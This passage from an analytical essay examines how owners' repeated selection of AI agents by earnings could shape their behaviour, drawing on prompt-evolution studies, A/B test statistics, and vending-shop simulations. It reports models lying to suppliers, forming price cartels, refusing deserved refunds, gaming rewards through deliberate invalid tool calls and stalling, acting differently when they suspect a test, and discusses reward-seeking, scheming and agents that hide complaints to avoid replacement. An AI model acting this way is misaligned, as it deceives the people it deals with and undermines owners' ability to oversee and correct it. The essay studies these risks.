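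Dosi and colleagues left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and they couldn't tell whether a firm that disappeared from their data had closed or stopped reporting. About half of all new firms fail within five years. Much of the selection may happen in those years, among firms too small or short-lived for the study to capture.

Ready-mixed concrete is useful for testing whether competition strengthens selection, because it is too expensive to transport far and so each area has its own market. Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, found that where plants are close together and builders can easily switch suppliers, the least productive plants are more productive than those elsewhere, and productivity varies less between plants. This could be because competition removes the worst plants or because it makes plants improve. Backus, in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with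 Competition?*, tested the first explanation in the same industry in three ways, including a model of which plants close. None of the tests showed stronger selection in more competitive markets. The plants apparently improved in response to competition, much as the American car dealers did.

Backus has the better evidence on this point. A market can have few bad plants because they closed or because they improved, and only Backus, the later study, tried to tell which had happened. Agents with fixed weights and prompts could improve only if their owners changed them.

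The best performers may not grow the most. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used tax records and found that firms' fixed assets grew fastest at middling levels of productivity and more slowly at both ends. An agent's owner could produce the same pattern. A shop's best-performing variant might earn its money from a few collectors of rare watches, and the shop wouldn't make many copies of it because there are so few customers to serve.

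### Which obstacles would remain for AI agents

Slow copying is the obstacle to selection that software removes most completely. A successful manufacturer may need years to build a second plant, but an owner can copy a good agent at once. The agent also loses less of its lead through staff turnover or changing habits. Rivals can't copy it as easily because they see its replies but not its prompt.

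Market power would still protect some owners. A bank whose customers rarely switch can keep a mediocre agent for years, just as an inefficient concrete plant can stay open if it has no nearby competitors. But the agent itself is not protected, because managers who want more profit can quickly test fifty variants and replace it, even if no competitor forces them to. Selection among a firm's agents can therefore be strong even when market selection among firms is weak. Most of the economic evidence is about selection among firms.

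Patient capital is likely to matter in both cases. Investors kept putting money into airlines despite losses, and they may do the same with AI companies. A manager may also keep an unprofitable agent because it attracts customers or because the manager chose it.

Factories differ in their buildings, managers, workers and locations, but thousands of deployed agents may use the same model with slightly different prompts, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. The easiest way to increase the variation is to switch between models from different developers, so a large part of the selection may be selection among developers.

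### What would settle the numbers

Companies that test agents on randomly assigned customers already have most of the data needed to estimate heritability. They could split each variant's customers into two random halves and calculate the correlation, across variants, between earnings in the two halves. A correlation of 0.25 would mean that a quarter of the variance in each half came from real differences between variants, and that share would be somewhat higher in the full test. The companies would then need to repeat the comparison later with new customers, because a lead that came from a holiday season or a passing fashion would appear in both halves.

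Measuring the selection differential requires records of every variant owners tried, what each earned, and whether the owner copied it. These would show how much more the copied variants earned than the average variant. Owners might usually copy the third-best variant because it is cheaper to run, or they might rarely test more than two.

Correlated traits are the hardest part to measure because luck in the earnings figures obscures the correlation. With heritability at 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 between exaggeration and earnings would appear as only 0.15, even if reviewers measured exaggeration perfectly. A researcher would need about 350 variants to have a good chance of detecting it. A company that compared 20 variants and found no significant correlation would have learned almost nothing about whether exaggeration and earnings are linked.

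Some of this work could start without any company's help, because Pilgrim and colleagues have published the data from their arithmetic markets, which include 1,151 agents with a known parent. Comparing parents with their offspring would give an estimate of how heritable token use is when prompts are rewritten. The 480 pairs from the runs without selection would be the most useful, because the market did not influence which agents became parents.

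## How quickly rounds of selection can follow one another

Selection changes a population faster if owners can run more rounds in a year. How long a round takes depends partly on whether the owner changes the prompt, the software around the model, or the model's weights, or switches to a different model. If no owner changed anything, bad agents would disappear only when the firms running them failed, and about half of new firms last at least five years.

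Prompts are the quickest to change. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches an agent's past conversations for mistakes and writes new system prompts. One run takes about an hour and costs $66 on average. Fine-tuning can be nearly as quick. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, trains its model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

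Changes to software take longer, though language models now do much of this work too. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou in which agents propose, program and test changes to the app's recommender. Kuaishou ran three copies of the system, and each produced about one change a week that was good enough to launch, compared with about one every twelve weeks for an engineer working by hand.

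New models come out every few months. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). By August, *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) was using Opus 4.8. When a developer retires an old model, agent owners who rent it have to switch, even if their agents were earning well.

An owner could run about 900 two-day tests in the five years it takes for half of new firms to fail. Most selection among agents will therefore probably happen inside firms rather than through bankruptcy.

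### Why measurement is usually the slowest step

Slingshot AI used Zhu and colleagues' program on Ash, its mental health chatbot. Writing the new prompts took an hour, but testing them on users took about two days. An owner who wants firm evidence about earnings may have to wait much longer. The usual rule for an A/B test is:

sessions per version ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (difference sought)²

Comparing two versions takes about 16 × (standard deviation of earnings per session ÷ difference to be detected)² sessions of each. The 16 is roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5 percent, the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the size sought, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both versions' averages. If earnings per session have a standard deviation of $10 and the owner is looking for a difference of $0.10, each version needs about 160,000 sessions.

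| Sessions a day for each version | Days to detect a $0.10 difference | Smallest difference detectable in eight days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 160 | $0.45 |
| 5,000 | 32 | $0.20 |
| 20,000 | 8 | $0.10 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | $0.04 |

Large owners can therefore select faster than small ones, or detect smaller improvements in the same time. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.06 percent at YouTube, with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points. Slingshot's tests typically had a standard error of about 3 percent, so even a 3 percent gain could easily have been luck.

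Sales are also harder to measure than attention. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, tested another automated system at Kuaishou, using a tenth of the live traffic for each new version. In the final test, the margin of error was about 16 times as wide for sales as for viewing time, so Kuaishou would have needed about 250 times as many users to measure sales as precisely. This gives owners a practical reason to select on engagement even if they care about profit.

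Jiang and colleagues' system raised sales by 4.8 percent in five rounds over eight days, while human experts raised them by 2.7 percent in ten rounds over fourteen days. The system's rounds were slightly longer than the experts' (1.6 days against 1.4), so automating the design work did not speed up the tests. The margins of error for the two sales increases overlap too much to establish that the system's final strategy was better.

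Even Kuaishou runs short of room for experiments. AgentX generated 374 ideas in three weeks, and reviewers and automated checks rejected 268 of them. Of the rejected ideas, 65 percent needed a setting that was already in use, usually by another experiment.

An owner can go faster by accepting weaker evidence. The shop with 1,000 sessions a day for each version needs 160 days to meet the usual standard. But if one version really earns $0.10 more, it has a 76 percent chance of being ahead after 10 days and a 92 percent chance after 40 days. A shop that always copies the current leader will sometimes copy the worse version, but on average it will still improve.

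Slingshot did much the same. In each of eight rounds it adopted the candidate with the biggest measured gain, provided it passed safety checks, and kept the old prompt if nothing did better. Only two of the eight results were statistically convincing on their own. Together, the measured gains suggest that 29 percent more users came back the next day, but part of that was chance. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimated the gain at 13 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 23. Their figures imply a heritability of about 0.28 in a typical test, close to the 0.25 assumed earlier for the shop with 100 variants.

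### Programs that write and choose variants

Researchers were already automating this kind of search in 2023, when Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues introduced Promptbreeder. Pilgrim and colleagues cite it and a similar tool, EvoPrompt, as earlier work on evolving prompts. Both programs keep the prompts that score best on a set of problems and have a language model write variations on them. Promptbreeder also changes the instructions the model follows to write those variations.

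SAGE adds a diagnosis. One agent suggests explanations for the mistakes in past results, several others check how common each mistake is, and a last group writes prompts to fix the most promising ones. A new prompt replaces the old one only if it does better. Zhu and colleagues compared this with other methods on three kinds of task, without changing the model that did the tasks:

| Method | Writing financial formulas | Labeling financial terms | Using apps |
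|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5% | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| GEPA (evolves prompts through self-critique) | 71.5% | 73.5% | 64.9% |
| ACE (adds notes after each example) | 85.0% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Random rewriting, given a list of errors | 85.5% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| Genetic algorithm (combines and alters prompts) | 85.5% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| SAGE | 86.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% |

SAGE barely outperformed random rewriting, and on one task it did slightly worse. An owner can therefore get most of the benefit from a simple program, as long as it has information about which errors to fix.

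Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce applied selection to the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around a model. Their method, DarwinX, takes an existing harness, adds something meant to help the agent with a task it fails, and runs the new version several times. The new version survives if it gains more than it loses and its losses on individual tasks stay within a fixed limit. It must then pass a second, stricter test before it can become a parent. DarwinX also keeps the versions that fail, because their edits may be useful in combination with others.

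With the model GPT-5.5 unchanged, this raised the score from 75.5 to 83.2 percent on a set of command-line tasks and from 43.5 to 93.0 percent on a set of 1,260 browser tasks. The number of browser tasks on which the agent took a forbidden shortcut, such as changing an app's data directly, fell from 293 to 17, though separate safeguards may have helped. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a simpler loop, in which one coding agent studies the code, scores and records of earlier harnesses and then writes a new one.

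Zhang and colleagues report only benchmark results. Slingshot used SAGE on real users, but selected for return visits, not revenue. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) reports a two-week test on a tenth of a service's live traffic, in which a fine-tuned version of the small model Qwen3-8B brought in 5.1 percent more than DeepSeek-V3 on one measure of sales. The test was a single comparison rather than repeated rounds of selection.

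Kuaishou's loops repeat, and AgentX produced changes worth more than 100 million yuan a year in revenue, but it was changing a recommender. Every part of the process in the market argument therefore exists somewhere, but none of these works reports a loop that repeatedly copies language-model agents according to the revenue each one earns.

### Testing without customers

Owners can avoid the wait for live results by testing on past data or simulated customers. In Wang and colleagues' system at YouTube, a fast loop runs every five minutes to propose changes or score them on past data. A slow loop chooses which of these to try on real users, where results take days or weeks. The team now runs about 100 experiments a week, up from one to ten when engineers did the work by hand.

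The shortcut works only to the extent that the offline test predicts live results. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. AgentX also designed recommender models, and 104 of them beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's algorithm on public data. Kuaishou tried 22 on real users, and only five did well.

Jiang and colleagues had more success with a language model that scored proposed strategies. Its overall scores correlated at 0.67 with live results, and in 87 percent of comparisons, a strategy that later succeeded scored higher than one that failed. A test that accurate can keep an owner from wasting traffic on bad ideas, but it would still pick the wrong strategy fairly often.

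Repeated selection makes the problem worse, because variants can improve on the test more than they improve on other tasks. In another DarwinX experiment, the score on the tasks used for selection rose from about 50 to 100 percent, while the score on 41 new tasks rose only from 61 to 68 percent, a gain of three tasks that could be due to chance. An owner who tracked only the score on the selection tasks would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

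### Costs that arrive after the test

In the earlier example of a shop whose sales agents exaggerate, exaggeration rose from 10 to 25 percent of conversations in ten rounds. With two-day rounds, this would take 20 days. If complaints took two months to arrive, those about the first new version would come in about 40 days after the tenth round ended.

The shop could wait for the complaints before copying a winner, but then it would complete about six rounds a year instead of 180. A competitor that didn't wait would pull ahead at first, and might stay ahead if few customers complained or sued. Slingshot's problem is harder. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes they ultimately care about, such as changes in patients' symptoms, appear too slowly to guide each change to the prompt.

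The market may also change before a long test finishes. A 160-day test that starts in August runs through the holidays and ends in January. If the shop runs both versions at once, they face the same season, but the winner may still be an agent that is unusually good at selling gifts.

### Many owners and few models

Many owners rent the same few models, which limits the variety that selection can work on and can give all the owners the same side effects. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, the link between short answers and wrong ones came from the model, so any owner who selected for short answers from that model on similar problems would probably get more wrong answers too, even with no contact between owners.

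Fine-tuning adds some variety, but competing products can still start from the same model. Chowdhry (2026), in *Cursor*, reported that Composer 2.5 started from the same public weights as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then trained its version further for long programming jobs.

A new model can also undo some earlier selection, because a harness that suits one model may not suit the next. On the 41 new tasks, Zhang and colleagues' method scored 68 percent with Opus 4.8 but only 56 percent with GPT-5.5, which scored 61 percent in an ordinary harness. The method had still improved on its own starting point by three tasks with each model. If developers release models every few months, a small shop whose tests take 160 days may never finish one before the model changes.

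### Whether owners notice in time

Owners sometimes catch a side effect before it spreads. In Slingshot's fourth round, a prompt that asked for shorter replies did acceptably on return visits but raised the share of sycophantic messages from 2.7 to 13.8 percent. Slingshot rejected the prompt because it was already measuring sycophancy in every round, which OpenAI was not doing before the GPT-4o update.

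Cursor noticed two problems with its Composer model after training had begun to produce them. Composer learned to deliberately make invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because Cursor was leaving those cases out of the training data. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor found the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation.

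Anthropic took longer to find several faults in Claude Code, its coding agent. On April 16, 2026, after weeks of internal testing had found no problem, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Broader tests then showed a 3 percent drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. A separate bug that kept deleting the agent's record of its own reasoning lasted from March 26 to April 10. Anthropic said users' complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation. The Decoder reported that Anthropic now requires every change to the system prompt to pass a broad set of tests for each model. This should catch more faults but will also make each round slower.

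Owners could notice slow changes more easily by comparing versions several rounds apart. By the A/B test formula, the shop's reviewers would have to read about 6,800 conversations from each version to detect a rise in exaggeration from 10 to 11.5 percent in a single round, but only about 100 from each to detect the rise from 10 to 25 percent over ten rounds. A shop that compares each version only with the one before it could therefore miss a change that would be obvious compared with last month's conversations.

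Keeping a few customers on the original version would give an even better comparison. Slingshot doesn't do this, because its policy is not to leave users on a prompt it strongly believes is worse.

Researchers would need records from many firms of when each variant spread and when the owner first noticed a problem to test whether selection outpaces owners' ability to notice its side effects. They could then use saved conversations to find when the problem began and count the rounds of selection before the owner noticed it. Slingshot's count for the sycophantic prompt would be zero. Selection would be outpacing owners if harmful traits at most firms had grown through five or ten rounds before anyone noticed, and had grown further at firms with faster rounds.

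## Whether selected agents keep their human heuristics

A lender's agents could become harsher over ten rounds of selection in three ways. They may act on the same human rules as before, with more of them following the harsh rules and fewer following the gentle ones. They may still have gentle rules but make exceptions where gentleness used to cost money. Or they may now represent profit as a goal and be harsh because harshness earns more. The lender's accounts could look the same in all three cases. But if conditions changed, agents with rules would keep following them, while agents that aim at profit would look for whatever now earned the most.

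### Why each outcome could happen

Suppose 70 of the lender's 100 agents accept any sincere promise to pay later, and 30 insist on a payment today. If the insistent agents collect more, copying could soon reverse those numbers, but every agent would still follow a rule it learned from people. Selection among finished variants can only change the mix, since copying doesn't alter the agents themselves. The population can still become ruthless using only human habits, because human writing includes advice on bluffing, haggling and wearing people down as well as on mercy.

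Rules also save computing. Suppose a shop's agent replaces any item that a customer reports broken. Working out each case from scratch, including how likely the customer is to be lying and how much they will spend in future, would cost 4 cents. If the rule is wrong once in 50 cases and each mistake costs $1, following it loses only 2 cents a case, so the agent with the rule earns more. Calculation pays only when:

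error rate of the rule × cost of an error > cost of calculating

If fraud increased until the rule was wrong one time in ten, the rule would lose 10 cents a case, and owners would start copying agents that calculate.

Heuristics can change gradually if owners revise their variants between rounds. "Never mislead a debtor" might become "never tell a debtor anything false", which lets an agent keep quiet about the debtor's right to dispute the debt. A later version might allow true statements that most debtors will misunderstand. Each revision is small and helps the agent collect a little more debt. The language of honesty would probably remain, because debtors trust it and reviewers look for it, and selection would remove only the applications of the rule that cost the owner money.

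An explicit aim is most useful when an agent's work varies, as Mallen and Shlegeris argued about training. An agent that collects credit-card debts may know a hundred tricks, few of which would help if the lender moved it to business loans. An agent that aims to recover money could work out new ones. It also needn't reason from scratch before every action. The AI safety organization Redwood Research points out in *Fitness-Seekers* that a model can cache most of its reasoning about how to score well. In familiar cases, an agent with an aim may therefore be nearly as cheap to run as one that follows a rule, and hard to distinguish from it.

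### A shop run by a helpful assistant

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. The agent's system prompt included the sentence "Your task is to generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave other items away. It also offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

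Some of this was incompetence. The agent told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and it quoted prices without looking up its costs. But Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had also made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, the model kept a human heuristic despite a direct instruction to make money.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer phase with newer models, better tools and more shops. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. The number of discounts then fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items by half. However, the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. The fall in discounts alone therefore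 greatly overstates how much stricter the agents became.

The shops became more profitable, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, and thought the profits might have come despite the chief executive. Better rules seem to have helped more than pressure to hit targets. Anthropic concluded that even in this phase the models made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice."

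Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. The agent there started with $1,000 and ruined itself financially by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

### Simulated vending machines

Andon Labs, the company that ran the shop with Anthropic, also tests models on a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that in the original version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that collapsed, often because the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

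Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives each model $500 and one simulated year. The simulation includes suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. Its system prompt is more direct than the office shop's. It states that maximizing profits and the bank balance is the agent's "primary goal" and includes the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". In a variant called the Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location and can email one another.

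The table lists models from earliest to latest, with their average balances in solo runs and the conduct Andon Labs reported from solo runs and the Arena. Most of the later results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Made false promises of refunds |
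| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers; never accepted offers to fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games; lied to suppliers; ignored complaints that deserved refunds |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Did not collude; lied to suppliers; kept goods that suppliers forgot to charge for |
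| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Did not collude; lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. The model then told a second supplier that the first one charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price.

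Some models were as unreliable with rivals as with suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site relaying a TechCrunch report. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

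In 2025 the office shop agent's costliest habit was generosity to customers, but by September 2026 several models were refusing refunds and inventing quotes. The two settings used different models, prompts and customers, and the office shop's customers were real colleagues who enjoyed talking an agent into bargains. Andon Labs also didn't select these models for their earnings, so the results are evidence of what agents do when an owner tells them to make money, not of how selection would change them.

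Bluffing about a competing offer is also an old human bargaining habit. A model could learn it from the same writing where it learned to be kind to customers, so the lies don't prove that the models had given up human heuristics. The models may have switched from the habits of a helpful assistant to those of a tough buyer.

The best evidence that these heuristics can bend comes from Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in one run the model wrote that fixing prices was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". By contrast, the office shop's agents had agreed to an onion contract that broke a 1958 law, but dropped the plan as soon as a member of staff told them about the law.

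Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the misconduct. If so, its rule against cheating has moved closer to profit maximization. But Anthropic may simply have trained the model harder against fraud than against price-fixing.

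### What an owner choosing on these scores would get

An owner who picked the model with the highest balance would get GPT-6 Astra, which never lied. But running Astra for a simulated year costs $810 in fees, against $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which cuts Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074 either way on Astra's balance alone, so the test doesn't reliably show which model earns more. Luck in the test could therefore decide whether Astra's honest conduct or Sol's dishonest conduct spreads.

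Some Claude models have behaved better than their predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model, and fewer cartels but lower scores than its predecessor's. Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and earned less than Opus 5. However, its balance also fell in solo play, where it had no rivals to collude with, so avoiding cartels can't explain that drop.

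The scores are also far below what a strong strategy could earn. Epoch AI, which republishes them, cites an estimate of about $63,000 a year, four times what Astra earned. An agent can therefore have profit as its stated goal and still miss most of the available profit, so low earnings don't show that an agent isn't aiming at profit.

Some models also behave differently because they suspect they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the simulation and recalled details from a paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, placed only small orders, and ranked 12th. A model's lies in a simulation may likewise be a poor guide to how it would treat a real supplier. According to TechFeed, Petersson responds that nobody has established that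 models distinguish a benchmark from real business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from real life.

### An instruction as a shorter route

An owner who wants profit-seeking agents can write "maximize profits" in the system prompt instead of waiting for rounds of selection. A similar instruction was enough to make 2026 models invent quotes and refuse refunds, so anyone who finds such behavior in a real business should check the prompt before attributing it to selection.

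The instruction doesn't replace an agent's heuristics, though. Sonnet 3.7 gave discounts despite its instructions, and GPT-6 Astra avoided lying under a prompt that made money the only measure of its performance. An agent can aim for profit and still have rules about how to pursue it, just as a human salesperson can work hard for a commission and refuse to cheat anyone.

Instruction and selection can also work together. If two models are told to maximize profit and one obeys more single-mindedly, an owner who copies the higher earner may be selecting for models that set aside their other rules more easily. Selection also works where an instruction would be awkward. A hospital might never tell its billing agent to put revenue above patients, but it could still renew whichever agent brings in the most revenue.

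### Agents that aim at being selected

Training might also produce an explicit aim that nobody specified. Redwood Research uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models that aim to be selected, or aim for an immediate cause of selection, such as a high reward. Training may favor these aims because they are simple and apply to every task. If aiming for a high score helps in every task, training reinforces that aim more often than a habit that helps only with tax forms.

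Fitness-seekers differ in what they want. A reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode, meaning all the work that shares one reward. Another kind wants each action to bring in as much later reward as possible. Training algorithms call this quantity the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If a model receives a single reward at the end, both kinds behave alike. They behave differently when training gives different actions different scores, and each action may then raise its own score at the expense of the rest. Similarly, a shop that ranks each agent by its own sales may favor agents that take customers from one another. Ranking whole teams could avoid this.

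A third kind, the influence-seeker, aims to be the model that does the work after release, and will give up reward now if that helps it stay. The equivalent for an owner would be an agent that aims to be renewed. It would earn well as long as the owner renewed good earners, but it might also hide complaints or make itself hard to replace.

Redwood Research contrasts fitness-seekers with two other kinds of model that could score just as well. A schemer seeks selection only as a means to some long-term goal. Scheming takes an extra step of reasoning, which may fade if training never requires it. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior. Of the three, it most resembles an agent that has kept its human heuristics, intact or altered. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, partly because some training methods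 let well-meaning models score almost as highly.

Developers could look for reward-seekers with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control of its own reward in a sealed environment. Accepting might lead the developers not to release the model, but a pure reward-seeker that believed the offer would still accept. A shop could similarly let its agent record imaginary sales and say openly that it will replace any agent that does. An agent that cares only about today's sales figure would record them. An agent that wants to be renewed would refuse, but so would an honest one, so the shop couldn't use the test to tell those two apart. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep removing the models they catch may end up with models that are better at avoiding notice.

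Redwood Research sees signs of reward-seeking in some current models. Developers can look for more signs by keeping a few careful checks out of training and later using them to test whether a model cheats for a high score. Cheating would be evidence of a problem, but it wouldn't prove that the model is reward-seeking, because a scheming model might also cheat to keep training from changing it.

Aims that apply everywhere may gain a bigger advantage as training becomes more varied. Suppose a developer is limited to 10,000 practice tasks. If the tasks are split evenly among 10 kinds, a trick that works on only one kind can help on 1,000 of them. If they are split among 1,000 kinds, the trick can help on only 10 tasks, while a strategy that works on every kind can still help on all 10,000.

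### How far this applies to owners' choices

This reasoning applies most directly to owners who fine-tune on results, as Cursor does with its coding model. These owners use earnings or customers' reactions as the training reward, and the agent may learn to pursue that reward over what the owners or customers want.

This applies less directly to owners who only choose among finished variants, because they can only spread an aim that some variant already has. But developers now train most models on a wide range of tasks, so training may already have made some variants lean toward pleasing whoever judges them, and owners would then spread that aim by choosing those variants.

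Owners' tasks are also narrower than developers'. If the reasoning about variety carries over, a shop whose agent only answers questions about watches should favor simple habits that suit watches. A company that runs one agent across retail, insurance and debt collection, and judges it by total earnings, would give agents with a general aim a bigger advantage. That reasoning is about how training changes a model, though, so applying it to owners' choices is plausible but untested.

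Rewriting prompts is an intermediate case. A program that revises prompts could add a line about revenue in any round, and the line would spread if it helped. In Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market, where the rewriting program had no information about the market, selection instead favored instructions to stay silent.

### Telling the outcomes apart

An owner who kept the original agents could compare them with their descendants on the same saved conversations, then change what pays and watch what the current agents do. The three outcomes predict different results:

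| Test | Same rules, new mix | Bent rules | Explicit aim at profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the original agents and the survivors the same old cases | Each survivor acts as its own ancestor did | Survivors state the old rule but make exceptions where these used to pay | Survivors depart from the old rule wherever profit is at stake |
| Let agents learn that honesty now earns more than exaggeration | No change until the owner copies different agents | Old exceptions remain, though they now lose money | Agents become more honest at once |
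| Move agents to an unfamiliar business | They bring their old habits along | They bring the old rules and the old exceptions along | They look for new ways to earn |

The second test is the most informative, because it makes good behavior more profitable. An agent that exaggerates from habit will keep doing so at a loss, while an agent that aims at profit will stop. The owner should put the new payoffs somewhere the agent would come across them in ordinary work, such as a sales report, rather than announce them as an instruction, since an obedient agent might stop exaggerating just to please the owner. The test should also run on real business if possible, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone.

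Agents' written reasons are weaker evidence. Fable 5 called price-fixing wrong and later considered it anyway, and an agent with cached reasoning may never mention profit. The owner would learn more from many cases that differ only in how much money is at stake. An agent might tell the truth about small debts and lie about large ones. If the debt size at which it starts lying rises when the penalty for lying doubles, the agent is probably weighing the gain from lying against the penalty, but if it stays the same, the agent is probably following a bent rule.

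Andon Labs could run a simple version of this in its existing simulation by giving Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol the same vending machine under three prompts: one asking them to serve customers well, one asking them to make a profit, and the current one. If the invented quotes disappeared under the first prompt, the instruction would be the likely cause. If they persisted, the models would already have had the habit, and an owner who never mentioned profit could still copy it.
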